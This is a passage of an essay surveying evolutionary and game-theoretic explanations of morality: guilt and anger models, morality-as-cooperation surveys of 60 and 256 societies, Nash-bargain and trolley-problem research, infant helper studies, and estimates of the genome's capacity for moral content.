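The players in the cake game and the donation game act without making moral judgements. Modellers call some of the outcomes fair or moral because they resemble what people approve of. If morality is only a pattern of behaviour, a short strategy that produces the pattern may fully describe it. But the strategies leave out guilt, resentment and the belief that some acts are wrong, so they are incomplete descriptions if morality includes these too.

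### What the early models leave out

Evolutionary explanations of morality tend to include very little about what morality is, as D'Arms complained in *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?* (2000). He distinguished morality from altruism, any behaviour that benefits others and disadvantages oneself, whatever its cause. Bees are altruistic in this sense but presumably not moral. D'Arms suggested that morality could plausibly be defined in terms of sanctions, including punishment and feelings of guilt, and argued that Skyrms's model of fair division doesn't fit this definition.

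In the cake game, a player who demands 7 when everyone else demands 5 gets nothing. He only has to notice the loss and lower his demand, so guilt would be redundant in the model. Since real people do feel guilty about taking too much, D'Arms thought the model misrepresents how fairness works. But guilt can still be useful outside the model. The greedy player loses 5 points at once, whereas a man who cheats a colleague may not lose the friendship until years later, and guilt could stop him sooner.

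Philip Kitcher made a related objection in 1999. In his view, the models may show how fair behaviour arises, but not where people get the "superstructure of concepts and principles" by which they judge it. A simulated player that demands 5 has no concept of greed and doesn't think another player that demands 7 is wronging it.

Neither objection shows that the missing parts need a long description. A tendency to feel guilty after refusing to help might take one more line of code, but the concept of wronging someone would probably take far more, for the reasons the first section gives for "humiliate".

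### Punishing and acting as if punishing

Alexander, who built many of these models, made a broader criticism. According to Veit, he distinguished people who conform to morality "thinly", by doing what it requires, from people who conform "thickly", by also having the appropriate beliefs, intentions and desires. Someone who gives to the poor only to improve his reputation conforms thinly. Alexander thought one could always read a model of strategies as a model of thin conformity. Such a model would show why people act as if they were punishing wrongdoers, but not "why people really punish".

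Volkov illustrates the problem with a world of people who behave as we do but have no moral motives. Each morning they recite two rules. They must punish anyone who doesn't share evenly, even when doing so leaves them worse off, and they must stop sharing if the people around them have stopped and are doing better. An evolutionary model of sharing fits these people exactly as well as it fits us, so it can't explain what makes us different from them.

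Alexander thought that adding psychology to the models wouldn't help, because a variable labelled "how good it is to punish" is still another number in the strategy. But he thought game theory could explain part of morality if combined with experimental psychology and research on how people decide with limited time and knowledge.

The objection matters less to philosophers who think a person can sincerely judge an act wrong without having any motivation to avoid it. On their view, a model without motives could still include moral judgement, but it would need some way to represent that judgement.

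### Doubts about the assumed conditions

Kitcher and the philosopher Arnon Levy also question whether the models resemble the conditions in which morality began. This objection would apply even if everyone agreed that morality is only behaviour. Our ancestors, for example, lived in small bands with many relatives, not in the large, randomly mixing populations of the replicator dynamics. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny modelled the cake game again in *Game theoretic explanations and the evolution of justice* (1998) and found that Skyrms's result survived some changes to his assumptions better than others.

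Payoffs are also ambiguous, since they can stand for either surviving offspring or whatever a person wants. The two conflict when a hunter enjoys an evening of gambling that leaves his children hungry. A model in which people copy whoever seems best off may therefore be a poor guide to which genes spread.

Veit regards Levy's criticism of the models as perhaps the most convincing, but defends them partly because behaviour doesn't fossilise, so there is little direct evidence to use instead. Levy's objection weakens the claim that evolution arrived at any particular short rule, but it gives no reason to expect that more realistic conditions would have produced a longer one.

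### Defining morality by emotions

Volkov tries to answer D'Arms and Alexander together, and leaves the objections about ancestral conditions for later work. He begins by giving D'Arms a definition from what the philosopher Jesse Prinz calls epistemic emotionism, the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions. In a simple version, an act is a moral matter if people tend to respond to it with emotions such as guilt and anger. Volkov admits that this version gets some cases wrong. A person may feel nothing about a wrong he did twenty years ago, and may feel intense shame after tripping in front of someone he is in love with, which isn't a moral matter.

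Like many psychologists, he then defines each emotion by what triggers it and what it disposes a person to do. A person's own wrongdoing triggers guilt, which disposes him to show regret in a way that involves some sacrifice. Unfair treatment triggers anger, which disposes him to correct the offender even if he loses something by doing so.

People can have a moral disposition without acting on it. Suppose a dictatorship forces people to inform on their neighbours. Those who feel terrible about it act just like those who inform willingly, but they have kept their morality. Volkov therefore looks for morality in the dispositions that influence people's choices, and asks whether those dispositions can spread.

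His example is a simulation of anger. Two hundred players on a network, most of them linked to nearby players, play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 2 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. These are the payoffs of the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus 2 points for each player.

Unemotional players care only about these points and copy strategies that do well. Emotional players suffer an extra loss whenever a partner defects against them, and may then punish that partner. They lose something by punishing but also gain satisfaction, and more vengeful players punish more often. Emotional players become defectors themselves only if the gain exceeds a fixed level of aversion to defecting.

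Suppose an emotional player cooperates but punishes defection with probability p, and punishment takes δ points from the offender. Defecting against this player earns 4 − pδ on average and cooperating earns 3, so cooperating is better if pδ > 1. Anger can therefore protect cooperation even if it only sometimes leads to punishment.

Players can change their strategy and, less often, their emotional type, depending on how well each type is doing nearby. Some populations settled into a stable mix of emotional and unemotional cooperators. Others consisted entirely of emotional players, some of whom cooperated while others defected. By Volkov's definition, only the second kind of population is completely moral, even though it includes defectors.

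### Whether the definition changes the subject

Volkov agrees that someone could still read his model as a description of behaviour, but he argues that this is no longer the natural reading, because the anger component would then represent nothing. An emotional player who decides not to punish is different from a player with no anger, though neither punishes. A psychopath could perhaps imitate the whole procedure, but Volkov thinks this interpretation becomes strained as models grow more complex. He concedes that no model can show what anger feels like. He thinks the evolutionary puzzle is why guilt and anger survived when they so often make people act against their own interests.

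This answers Alexander if "really punishing" means punishing because of an inner state that being wronged sets off, but not if the phrase requires a feeling. Suppose the rule-followers add to their morning recital that when someone cheats them, they should become more ready to hurt him and count his loss as their gain. By the functional definition, they would now be capable of anger, although they might still feel nothing.

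The model also doesn't clearly separate moral anger from ordinary resentment. A player who defects against everybody but is furious when others defect against him counts as moral. Players respond only to their own losses. None of them gets angry on behalf of a stranger or represents the idea that the offender had a duty, so Kitcher's concepts are still missing. Volkov calls the sketch "woefully bad" as a serious model of anger. He offers it as a counterexample to the claim that no interesting definition of morality can be modelled, which doesn't require it to be realistic.

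The model also adds the satisfaction of revenge to an emotional player's payoff. If players compare these adjusted payoffs when they change type, anger can spread because revenge is pleasant, whether or not it helps them get food or have children. The earlier problem of what payoffs stand for matters more when they include feelings.

Anger takes little space to describe in the model. One bit records whether a player has it, and four numbers and a curve, shared by all players, specify how it works. As with the reputation rules, this description leaves out how a player recognises the trigger. Psychologists don't agree on what the trigger is. Some define anger as a response to threats, while others include blocked goals and unfairness. Each definition would give anger a different description length.

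### Guilt as a reason to apologise

Researchers who model guilt usually make a weaker claim. In *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, O'Connor (2016) accepts that emotions are not behaviours, but argues that game theory can show when guilt benefits people through the behaviour it causes. If guilt causes a behaviour in humans, the conditions under which that behaviour spreads should also favour guilt.

*When it's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) applies this reasoning to apology. Its players are also in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A strategy called grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects and then always defects, so a single mistake ends cooperation. "Guilt-prone" players follow the same strategy except that they apologise after a mistake and forgive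 a partner who apologises. Fakers also apologise but keep defecting.

An apology that requires giving up points can separate guilt-prone players from fakers. Suppose the chance of another round is 0.95, so a pair can expect 19 more. Forgiveness raises a guilt-prone player's score from 1 to 2 in each of them, so it is worth about 19 points if nobody makes another mistake. A faker scores 3 instead of 1 for one round, gaining about 2 points, before he has to apologise again. Giving up 5 points to apologise is therefore worthwhile for the guilt-prone player but not for the faker. If fakers convince their partners only half the time, their expected gain falls to about 1 point, and a smaller sacrifice is enough to deter them. In the simulations, guilty apology was most likely to evolve when relationships lasted long, apologies did not require giving up too many points, and guilt was hard to fake.

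Rosenstock and O'Connor say that "guilt-prone" refers to a way of behaving and that their players have no emotions. They grant that people could have evolved to apologise without guilt, just as animals other than giraffes can eat without long necks. Since people do feel guilt, they ask only what benefits could have outweighed its costs. They largely concede Alexander's point about the models and rely on psychology to connect the behaviour to the feeling. In description length, their version of guilt adds two instructions to grim trigger, one to apologise and one to forgive. The model assumes that the two come together without explaining how they became linked.

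### Guilt that depends on the other person

In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) subtract γ from a player's payoff each time he feels guilty. Guilt-prone players refuse to help in the first round, and those who reform after feeling guilty help from then on. With non-social guilt, a player feels guilty however his partner behaves. With social guilt, he feels none towards a partner who also refuses and shows no remorse, but finding out what his partner feels reduces his payoff by a further small amount, γₛ.

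The table gives total payoffs over ten rounds of the donation game with b = 3, c = 1, γ = 2 and γₛ = 0.1.

| Strategy | Against a remorseless refuser | Against its own kind |
|---|---|---|
| Remorseless refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Non-social guilt, then help | −11 | 16 |
| Social guilt, then help | −1 | 15.9 |

A person with non-social guilt refuses to help once, suffers for it, and then helps a remorseless partner nine times without getting help in return. Social guilt prevents this exploitation. Once remorseless refusers are rare, though, people with non-social guilt do slightly better because they don't spend effort watching others. As they replace people with social guilt, remorseless refusers can return.

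Guilt also has to be strong enough to make reform worthwhile. A player who feels guilty but goes on refusing keeps c in every round but loses γ to guilt, so he does better by reforming only if γ is greater than c. But if γ is far greater than c, guilt-prone players lose too much in the first round. When any player could meet any other, social guilt was most common when γ was close to c, and non-social guilt did not evolve at all.

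Both kinds survived when players interacted only with their neighbours on a network, because guilt-prone players formed clusters that partly protected them from refusers. But on a regular grid with b = 4, unconditional helpers who felt no guilt became the most common type over a wide range of costs. This gives some support to D'Arms's worry about redundancy, since a social structure that protects helpers can make guilt largely unnecessary.

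The players chose among only six strategies, which takes less than three bits. Choosing between always helping and always refusing takes one bit, so guilt added less than two bits, plus two numbers for how much it lowers a player's payoff. This count leaves out how a player would recognise remorse in someone else.

None of these models shows that guilt evolved for the benefits they describe. *An evolutionary account of guilt*, a reply to Grant Ramsey and Michael Deem's theory, argues that guilt is unlikely to be an adaptation, and that a clever story about how it could have evolved is not enough. If people instead build guilt out of other capacities, a description of what they inherit does not need to list guilt separately.

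### Players with written motives

A more recent approach gives players their motives in English. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, simulated a band of hunter-gatherers in which a language model chose each person's actions. People could gather plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children. A written instruction made each of them one of four types:

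- Universal people help everyone and never rob or fight, even if others exploit them.
- Reciprocal people help those who also care about others.
- Kin-focused people help only their relatives.
- Selfish people want to live long and have many children, but do nothing to raise them.

Each run began with two people of each type, and children always inherited their parent's type. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps.

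| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal and reciprocal morality are the most stable and that selfishness does badly in every setting. The survival counts support this only loosely. With plentiful food, reciprocal people survived no more often than selfish people, and kin-focused people did best. Zhou and colleagues repeated the simulation with two other language models only in this setting, and kin-focused people did best with both. Each of the other settings had only four runs, so a difference between two survivals and three means very little.

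Universal people, who help everyone, survived every run in which nobody could see anyone's type. Zhou and colleagues suggest that universal people avoid the time and mistakes involved in judging others. This explanation resembles the problem that private opinions cause for reputation rules, but four runs are weak evidence for it.

The simulation's design determined much of the outcome. Newborns had so little health that they usually needed food from a parent, and the instructions forbade selfish parents to provide any. The program also told everyone who their parents and children were, so nobody needed the cues that real people use to recognise kin. Each person filled in a long memory form that included a plan to retaliate if a hunter had not shared his meat after three steps. The types could become more or less common, but no new motive could arise.

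Unlike the players in earlier models, these simulated people write out their reasons before they act. Volkov suggests that a purely behavioural reading looks less plausible when a neural network produces the behaviour. But here the instruction supplied the motive, and a second prompt told the model to check that its answer fitted the assigned type. Another language model could guess the type from the behaviour in 89 per cent of cases, which shows that the model played its part consistently, as a good actor would.

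The instructions for each type are about 100 to 180 words long. At the rate used earlier for Anthropic's constitution, that is roughly a thousand bits, compared with fewer than three for choosing a strategy in the guilt model. The language model has already learned what words such as "fair" and "exploit" mean, so the simulation starts with the concepts that Kitcher found missing. But the model learned them from people who already had a morality, so the simulation can't explain where those concepts came from.

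### Whether morality is one thing

All these disputes assume that morality can be defined, which the philosophers Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery doubt. They argue that the judgements different cultures treat as moral may have no common feature, such as a concern with justice or a role in cooperation. Moral rules are especially hard to distinguish from other rules, such as those of etiquette.

Volkov replies that researchers can choose a definition to suit their inquiry, as long as they state it. This is enough for his purpose, since refuting Alexander takes only one reasonable definition that a model can represent. Choosing a definition this way is less helpful for measuring complexity, because the choice can decide the answer. Morality is easier to describe briefly if it is defined as whatever sustains cooperation than if it includes every act that people feel guilty or angry about.

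Darwin, in a passage Veit quotes, wrote that if people lived exactly as hive-bees do, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. The feeling of duty might be the same as ours, and perhaps just as short to describe, but the list of duties would be very different, so a complete description of a morality needs both.

If Stich and Machery are right, no single principle will generate that list for every culture. The list could still be short if it had only a few simple entries, even if they had nothing in common.

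## How well a few principles predict people's moral judgements

The theory of morality-as-cooperation offers a short list of this kind. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, argue that people call a behaviour moral when it solves a problem of cooperation, a situation in which everyone involved can gain. Biologists and game theorists have described many such problems, and the theory covers seven solutions to them.

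| Problem | Behaviour that solves it |
|---|---|
| Relatives share genes | Helping family |
| People gain by acting together | Helping one's group |
| Someone could take a favour and never repay it | Returning favours and avenging injuries |
| Rivals could injure each other in a fight | Showing bravery, so that the weaker side backs down |
| The same, seen from the weaker side | Respecting superiors |
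| Two people want something they can divide | Dividing it fairly |
| Two people want something that one already has | Respecting property |

Hamilton's rule, tit-for-tat and the cake game model three of the seven behaviours. If all seven follow from game theory, the list has low conditional complexity, meaning that someone who knows the theory needs little extra information to specify it. The main prediction is that people in every society will regard all seven behaviours as good.

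### Sixty societies

Curry and colleagues tested the prediction on an archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' accounts of peoples they have lived among. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms in 60 societies around the world. Two of them read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that looked relevant. The coders often disagreed about whether a paragraph contained a moral judgement of a given behaviour, but never about whether the judgement was favourable.

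Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed dominance.

The test was easier to pass than this result suggests. The coders counted any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and an ethnographer who calls an act theft implies that it is wrong. Even so, they found approval in only 264 of the 420 combinations of seven behaviours and 60 societies, ranging from 54 societies for property to nine for fair division. Curry and colleagues attribute much of this variation to thin records, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also showed approval of more of the seven behaviours.

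A list of approved behaviours doesn't settle what people should do when two of them conflict. The coders came across nine conflicts between helping family and helping the group. They had the impression that family came first in some societies and the group in others. Ross's seven duties also lacked a rule for resolving conflicts, but a rule for these behaviours would have to differ between societies.

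### Counting words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to 256 societies by using a program to analyse the texts. They drew up two lists of words and phrases for each value, 14 in all. One list covered upholding the value and the other violating it, with entries such as "kept her promise" and "deadbeat dad". The program measured the share of each paragraph that came from the lists. This table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

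| Value | Hand coding, 60 societies | Program, same 60 | Program, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery (the program also counted generosity) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Respect | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fair division | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

The program flagged most values too often. For example, human coders found family values in 138 of 2,436 paragraphs, while the program flagged 579, of which only 110 were correct. It agreed with the human coders on about 80 per cent of paragraphs, but a program that always answered "no" would have agreed on 94 per cent. Alfano and colleagues assume that the program overestimates by about the same amount everywhere, and conclude that the values are roughly as common in the other 196 societies as in the original 60. That may be right, but the program adds little independent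 evidence for it.

In the paragraphs Alfano and colleagues examined, one ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. Another reported that Pashtun parents encourage their children to steal, as a sign of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues see such cases as competition between the seven values, not as rejection of any of them. This interpretation defends the list but makes it less informative, because almost any verdict is compatible with seven values if their order of importance can vary freely.

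### Elements and molecules

Supporters of the theory have also proposed that the seven values combine as chemical elements do. Each value can be present or absent in a more complex one, which gives 2⁷ − 1 = 127 combinations, including the seven values on their own. They looked for an example of each of the 21 possible pairs and found one for each. Filial piety combines family and respect, honour combines reciprocity and bravery, and queuing combines fair division and property. If each value can also appear as its opposite, such as theft for property, there are 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 combinations, and if the proportions matter too, the number is unlimited.

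Seven bits are enough to identify one of the 127 combinations, but not to work out what it requires. In the proposal, combining family and fair division gives gavelkind, the custom of dividing a dead man's property equally among his sons. Combining family and property gives primogeniture, under which the firstborn inherits. But someone who knew only "help your family" and "respect whoever had it first" might just as well conclude that each child should keep whatever he picked up first.

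Finding an example for every pair is also a weak test, because the researchers chose the examples and decided whether they fitted. They accept that the theory doesn't predict which combinations will occur. They compare it with the alphabet, whose 26 letters make more than 600,000 English words. The comparison also shows the proposal's limits, because listing which combinations of letters are words takes a long dictionary, even though the alphabet is short.

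### Five foundations or seven

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues originally named five concerns in their moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Alfano and colleagues object that the theory does not treat family, reciprocity, bravery or property as separate concerns.

The length of a theory depends on how much it takes to say what belongs in each category, so having five categories rather than seven doesn't make Haidt's theory shorter. The 14 word lists of Alfano and colleagues have 3,053 entries. Picking one word from a vocabulary of 65,536 takes 16 bits, so the lists amount to tens of thousands of bits, and they still don't enable a program to recognise the values reliably. According to *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, the equivalent dictionary for Haidt's theory has grown from about 32 words for each foundation in its first version to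 about 210 for each construct it measures in its second.

The number of categories also depends on how researchers divide them. Haidt's group split fairness into equality and proportionality after a study of 25 populations, which Kara-Yakoubian (2024) describes in *Decoding morality across cultures*. Avataneo, Norman and Persico modelled each of the original five foundations as a change to the payoffs of a two-player, two-move game. In this very simple model, the five were distinguishable and evolutionarily stable, but some smaller sets could describe all the same stable preferences.

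Knowing that a value matters to someone is also different from predicting their moral judgements. In 2019 Curry and others published a questionnaire in which people say which considerations are relevant to right and wrong in one part and make moral judgements in another. *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* notes that in the original study the seven-value model fitted the relevance answers well but did not fit the judgements well.

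### Dividing the proceeds

In *Moral cognition as a Nash product maximizer*, André, Debove and colleagues (2022) try to replace such lists with a single formula. They assume that natural selection favours people who look like good partners. Someone who takes all he can today may find nobody willing to work with him tomorrow. In their two-player model, this trade-off leads people to a version of the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. They propose that moral intuition calculates this bargain in every area of life.

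Suppose that Rosa works for three hours in a market garden and Tom works for one. Together they earn 100, and each would rather have stayed at home than work for less than 10 an hour. If Rosa receives x, her gain is x − 30 and Tom's is (100 − x) − 10, so the product is

(x − 30)(90 − x)

| Rosa's and Tom's shares | Rosa's gain | Tom's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 20 | 40 | 800 |
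| 60 and 40 | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| 75 and 25 | 45 | 15 | 675 |

The formula gives Rosa 60, which fits the common intuition that she should get more because she did more. Experiments with economic games confirm that people take effort and talent into account when they divide money. But 60 is less than she would get if the money were divided in proportion to hours worked.

People in the same bargain can disagree about what is fair. In a comment published with *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe a 2014 experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The proceeds could be split equally, or three-quarters could go to the harder worker. The harder worker thought the unequal split was fairer, and the other player thought the equal split was. Curry and colleagues reply that self-interested people will prefer whichever cooperative arrangement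 gives them most. If so, a formula for the fair bargain doesn't predict what either player will call fair.

André and colleagues use a generalised formula that lets one side's gain count for more than the other's. If Rosa's gain has weight α and Tom's has weight 1 − α, her share is 30 + 60α. She gets 50 when α is one-third and 75 when α is three-quarters, so the formula can produce either player's favourite split. Unless something else fixes the weights, it predicts only that both should gain and that nothing should be wasted.

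The solution also depends on what each side could earn without the other. If Rosa could earn 60 for the same three hours elsewhere and Tom could earn 20 for his one, the product becomes (x − 60)(80 − x), and Rosa's share rises to 70 even though her work in the garden is the same. Some people would accept this as the market rate, but others would say she is using her better prospects to take money from Tom.

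Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people about the morality of two scenarios in which theory picks out a "rational" solution. In one, more than 80 per cent considered this solution, the Nash bargain, immoral. In the other, "immoral" was the most common answer. Two scenarios can't refute a theory of all morality, but they count against the idea that people generally see the Nash bargain as right. The Nash bargain also gives no weight to anyone who has nothing to offer, such as an animal or a person not yet born.

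### A grammar for trolley problems

A bargain explains even less well why people object to some ways of saving lives. Suppose six people know that a runaway trolley will threaten five of them, but don't know which five. All six would agree in advance to any plan that sacrificed one to save the other five, since each would then have a five-in-six chance of surviving. Yet most people accept some of these sacrifices and condemn others.

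The legal scholar John Mikhail explains the difference by comparing moral judgement to a fluent speaker's unspoken grasp of grammar. In his theory of universal moral grammar, the mind first turns a story into a diagram of who did what, what it caused and which effects were means to the person's goal. It then applies a few rules. One prohibits intentional battery and killing. Another, the principle of double effect, allows an act that causes harm if the harm is a side effect rather than a means to the goal, the good outweighs it and there is no better option.

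In 2007 Marc Hauser, Fiery Cushman, Mikhail and others published several thousand website visitors' answers to four versions of the problem. In each, one man dies and five people live.

| What the person does | The man's death is | Judged permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the trolley onto a side track where a man is standing | a side effect | 85% |
| Pushes a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley | a means | 12% |
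| Turns the trolley onto a loop, where a heavy man's body stops it | a means | 56% |
| Turns the trolley onto a loop, where a heavy object stops it after it hits a man | a side effect | 72% |

The distinction between means and side effects correctly predicts which case in each pair people accept more readily. This is a success for a short principle, particularly as most people who drew the distinction couldn't explain it adequately. But the gap in acceptance is 73 percentage points in the first pair and only 16 in the second. The principle also forbids using the heavy man on the loop, which a majority allowed.

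Something besides the means principle must therefore matter, and it may be physical force. In 2009 the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues found that 31 per cent of people approved of pushing the man off the footbridge by hand, while 63 per cent approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a distant switch. His death is a means in both cases, so a description of people's verdicts needs at least one more condition to account for the difference.

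In a 2020 study of 70,000 people in 42 countries, Edmond Awad and colleagues found the same ordering of cases in every country. People found it most acceptable to divert the trolley onto a side track, less acceptable to use the man on the loop, and least acceptable to push a man. The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied substantially between countries. So a few conditions can predict which of two cases people will judge more harshly, but not how many people in a given country will accept each one.

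Smith and Kurzban use trolley problems to argue against morality-as-cooperation. They cite a finding that people are more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, but judge the two acts equally impermissible. If moral judgement were a device for helping family, we would expect people to condemn the first act less. Curry and colleagues answer that evolved strategies take the form of rules, not calculations of the best result, so they will sometimes give results that seem perverse. This reply is reasonable, but Curry and colleagues don't specify which rule people use, as Mikhail does in his theory.

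Mikhail's rules are short only because they apply to a diagram that already contains much of the interpretation. The footbridge story never mentions battery, consent or means, so readers have to infer all three from what they know about bodies, trolleys and other people's plans. Stern judging was also short because much of the interpretation had been done before the rule was applied.

### "What if everyone did that?"

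Some acts seem wrong even though they break no established rule and do no harm on their own. In 2020 Sydney Levine and colleagues studied such cases with a story about fishermen who share a lake and could use a new, more powerful hook. One man using the hook would not affect the fish population, but if many used it, the fish would die out.

Levine and colleagues proposed that people judge an act by imagining what would happen if everyone who wanted to do it felt free to. Suppose the lake could support five of the new hooks. On this view, the man may use his if three fishermen want one, but not if 15 do, even if none of the others has started. Someone who looked only at the effects of the man's act would allow it in both cases, and someone with a fixed rule about hooks would give the same answer in both. In the experiments, adults' judgements depended on how many others were interested, and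 children's followed a similar pattern.

This principle is close to Kant's universal law but avoids a familiar problem with it. If everyone became a dentist, nobody would grow food, yet becoming a dentist isn't wrong. Levine's version counts only the people who want to become dentists, and there are few of them. Applying the principle still requires deciding what counts as the same action. The lake might be ruined if the action is "using the new hook", but probably not if it is "using the new hook on my birthday". Levine and colleagues present universalisation as one method among several, alongside following rules and weighing outcomes.

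*Resource-rational contractualism* brings these methods together. It argues that people aim for agreements everyone involved would accept, but don't have time to negotiate every encounter, so they use shortcuts such as following a rule or adding up the effects on everyone. In related experiments on when people may break a rule, Levine and colleagues found that participants' answers depended partly on what the people affected would have agreed to if asked.

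The theory's one aim and handful of methods can be described briefly, but to predict a particular verdict it must also specify which shortcut a person will use and when they will abandon it. If researchers choose the shortcut after they have seen the verdict, they can explain almost any verdict. The theory must also describe the agreements themselves. Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner argue in the title of *Contractualist moral cognition needs a legalese-of-thought* that a contractualist mind would need something like a legal language, and contracts written in legal language can be long.

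### Babies and helpers

If people inherit a few simple moral principles, babies might show signs of these principles before anyone could have taught them. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character helped by pushing it up, and another pushed it down. When the experimenters offered both characters to the babies, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. If the six-month-olds had chosen at random, the chance of all 12 picking the helper would have been 1 in 4,096.

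In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out that the climber bounced when it reached the top. They found that babies preferred whichever character appeared with the bouncing, whether that character helped or hindered the climber. Other laboratories got mixed results.

Researchers at 37 laboratories on five continents, including Hamlin, then repeated the hill experiment together. They tested 1,018 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, and 567 met the conditions for inclusion. Of the babies who saw the helper and the hinderer, 49 per cent chose the helper. In a control version, where the characters pushed an object without eyes, 56 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither result differed reliably from chance.

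The laboratories used videos so that every baby would see the same thing, whereas the babies in the original study watched a live show. This difference might have affected the result, and the effect could still exist in older babies or with other scenes. But the new study was about 20 times as large as the original and is much stronger evidence. Bloom had also cited research with babies in his comment on *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, where he suggested that a dislike of hitting might be closer to the core of morality than respect for property. The hill experiment makes an early and general preference for helpful characters much less certain, though it doesn't test Bloom's suggestion directly.

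### Intentions, taboos and property

Mikhail's grammar depends on what a person intended, but not everyone gives intentions the same importance. In a 2016 study of ten societies, eight of them small-scale, the anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues found that people in some of them condemned an accidental wrong almost as severely as a deliberate one. *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (2016), a reply on the website Cognition and Culture, points out that people everywhere could take intentions into account but do so differently in different places. If so, a description of people's verdicts would still have to specify when intentions matter in each place.

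Religion and country both affect how people judge others' thoughts. Wormley, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Morality of mentality and culture*, found that American Protestants judged immoral thoughts as negatively as immoral actions, while American Jews did not. Americans also generally judged such thoughts less severely than members of the same religion in other countries did. In seven societies, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) found evidence of what they call *moral parochialism*, a tendency to condemn a wrong less if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approved it.

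Theories built on cooperation have particular difficulty explaining purity. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticises morality-as-cooperation for neglecting disgust. Bloom gives the example of a man caught having sex with a pig. People are outraged, but hardly because they think he is a bad cooperator. Curry and colleagues reply that bestiality might be shameful because it suggests that a man can't attract a partner. They also suggest cooperative explanations for rules about incest, adultery and arranged marriage.

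Some of these explanations are plausible, but they are too easy to produce. Smith and Kurzban raised the Hindu ban on killing cows. Curry and colleagues answered that people may see cows as family, as a symbol of the group, as creatures that deserve gratitude or as a sign of wealth. Any of these would bring the ban under one of the seven headings, but none explains why it protects cows and not goats, so a full description would still have to mention cows. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* instead looks for categories in traditional lists of acts that bring divine punishment, because existing theories may not cover everything that non-Western societies treat as wrong.

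Two societies may share a principle but apply it to different things. In Islamic law, even unrelated children nursed by the same woman count as siblings and may not marry. A blow can be an assault, a punishment or part of a boxing match, and morality-as-cooperation predicts a different verdict on each. Curry and colleagues found respect for property in 54 of their 60 societies, but the societies differed widely over who could own what. Some allowed slavery, so helping a slave to escape would have broken the rule against taking other people's property.

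## How much moral content the genome could carry

People learn from their society some of what their moral judgments depend on, such as who may own what. The part they inherit has to fit into the genome. Inherited principles would have to be short if the genome could carry only a little moral information, but people might be born with many separate values if it could carry a lot.

### The size of the genome

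The human genome has about 3.1 billion DNA letters, or base pairs. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to store, and the whole genome takes about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

Selection seems to have shaped only a small part of the genome's 775 megabytes. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, put the share under detectable selection at less than 15 per cent, or 116 megabytes, and a 2014 study they cite put it at 8.2 per cent, or 64 megabytes. Even these regions probably hold less than two bits per base pair, because different sequences can often do the same job. But the rest of the genome could hold a good deal of information in total, spread too thinly for anyone to detect selection at a single site. So 64 megabytes is a rough estimate, and the only firm upper limit is the full 775 megabytes.

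The same DNA also builds the liver, the eyes and the immune system, and nobody knows how much of it affects social behaviour. But even one-thousandth of the 64 megabytes would hold about three texts as long as Anthropic's constitution. The genome's limited capacity therefore doesn't by itself show that inherited morality must be simple.

Nor does it limit the morality of adults, who also learn from other people. If a genome and a lifetime's experience together determine what an adult thinks is right, then

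K(adult morality) ≤ K(genome) + K(experience) + a small error term

The second term can be large. A child who hears 10,000 words a day for 15 years receives up to 60 megabytes from speech alone, at the rate used earlier for the constitution. That is about as much as the functional part of the genome. A person can memorise several hundred religious rules without any of them being encoded in his DNA.

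DNA also does nothing without a living cell to read it. The cell acts as the interpreter described in the first section, so the ceiling applies only to the conditional complexity of innate dispositions, given a fertilised egg and a womb.

### How fast selection can add information

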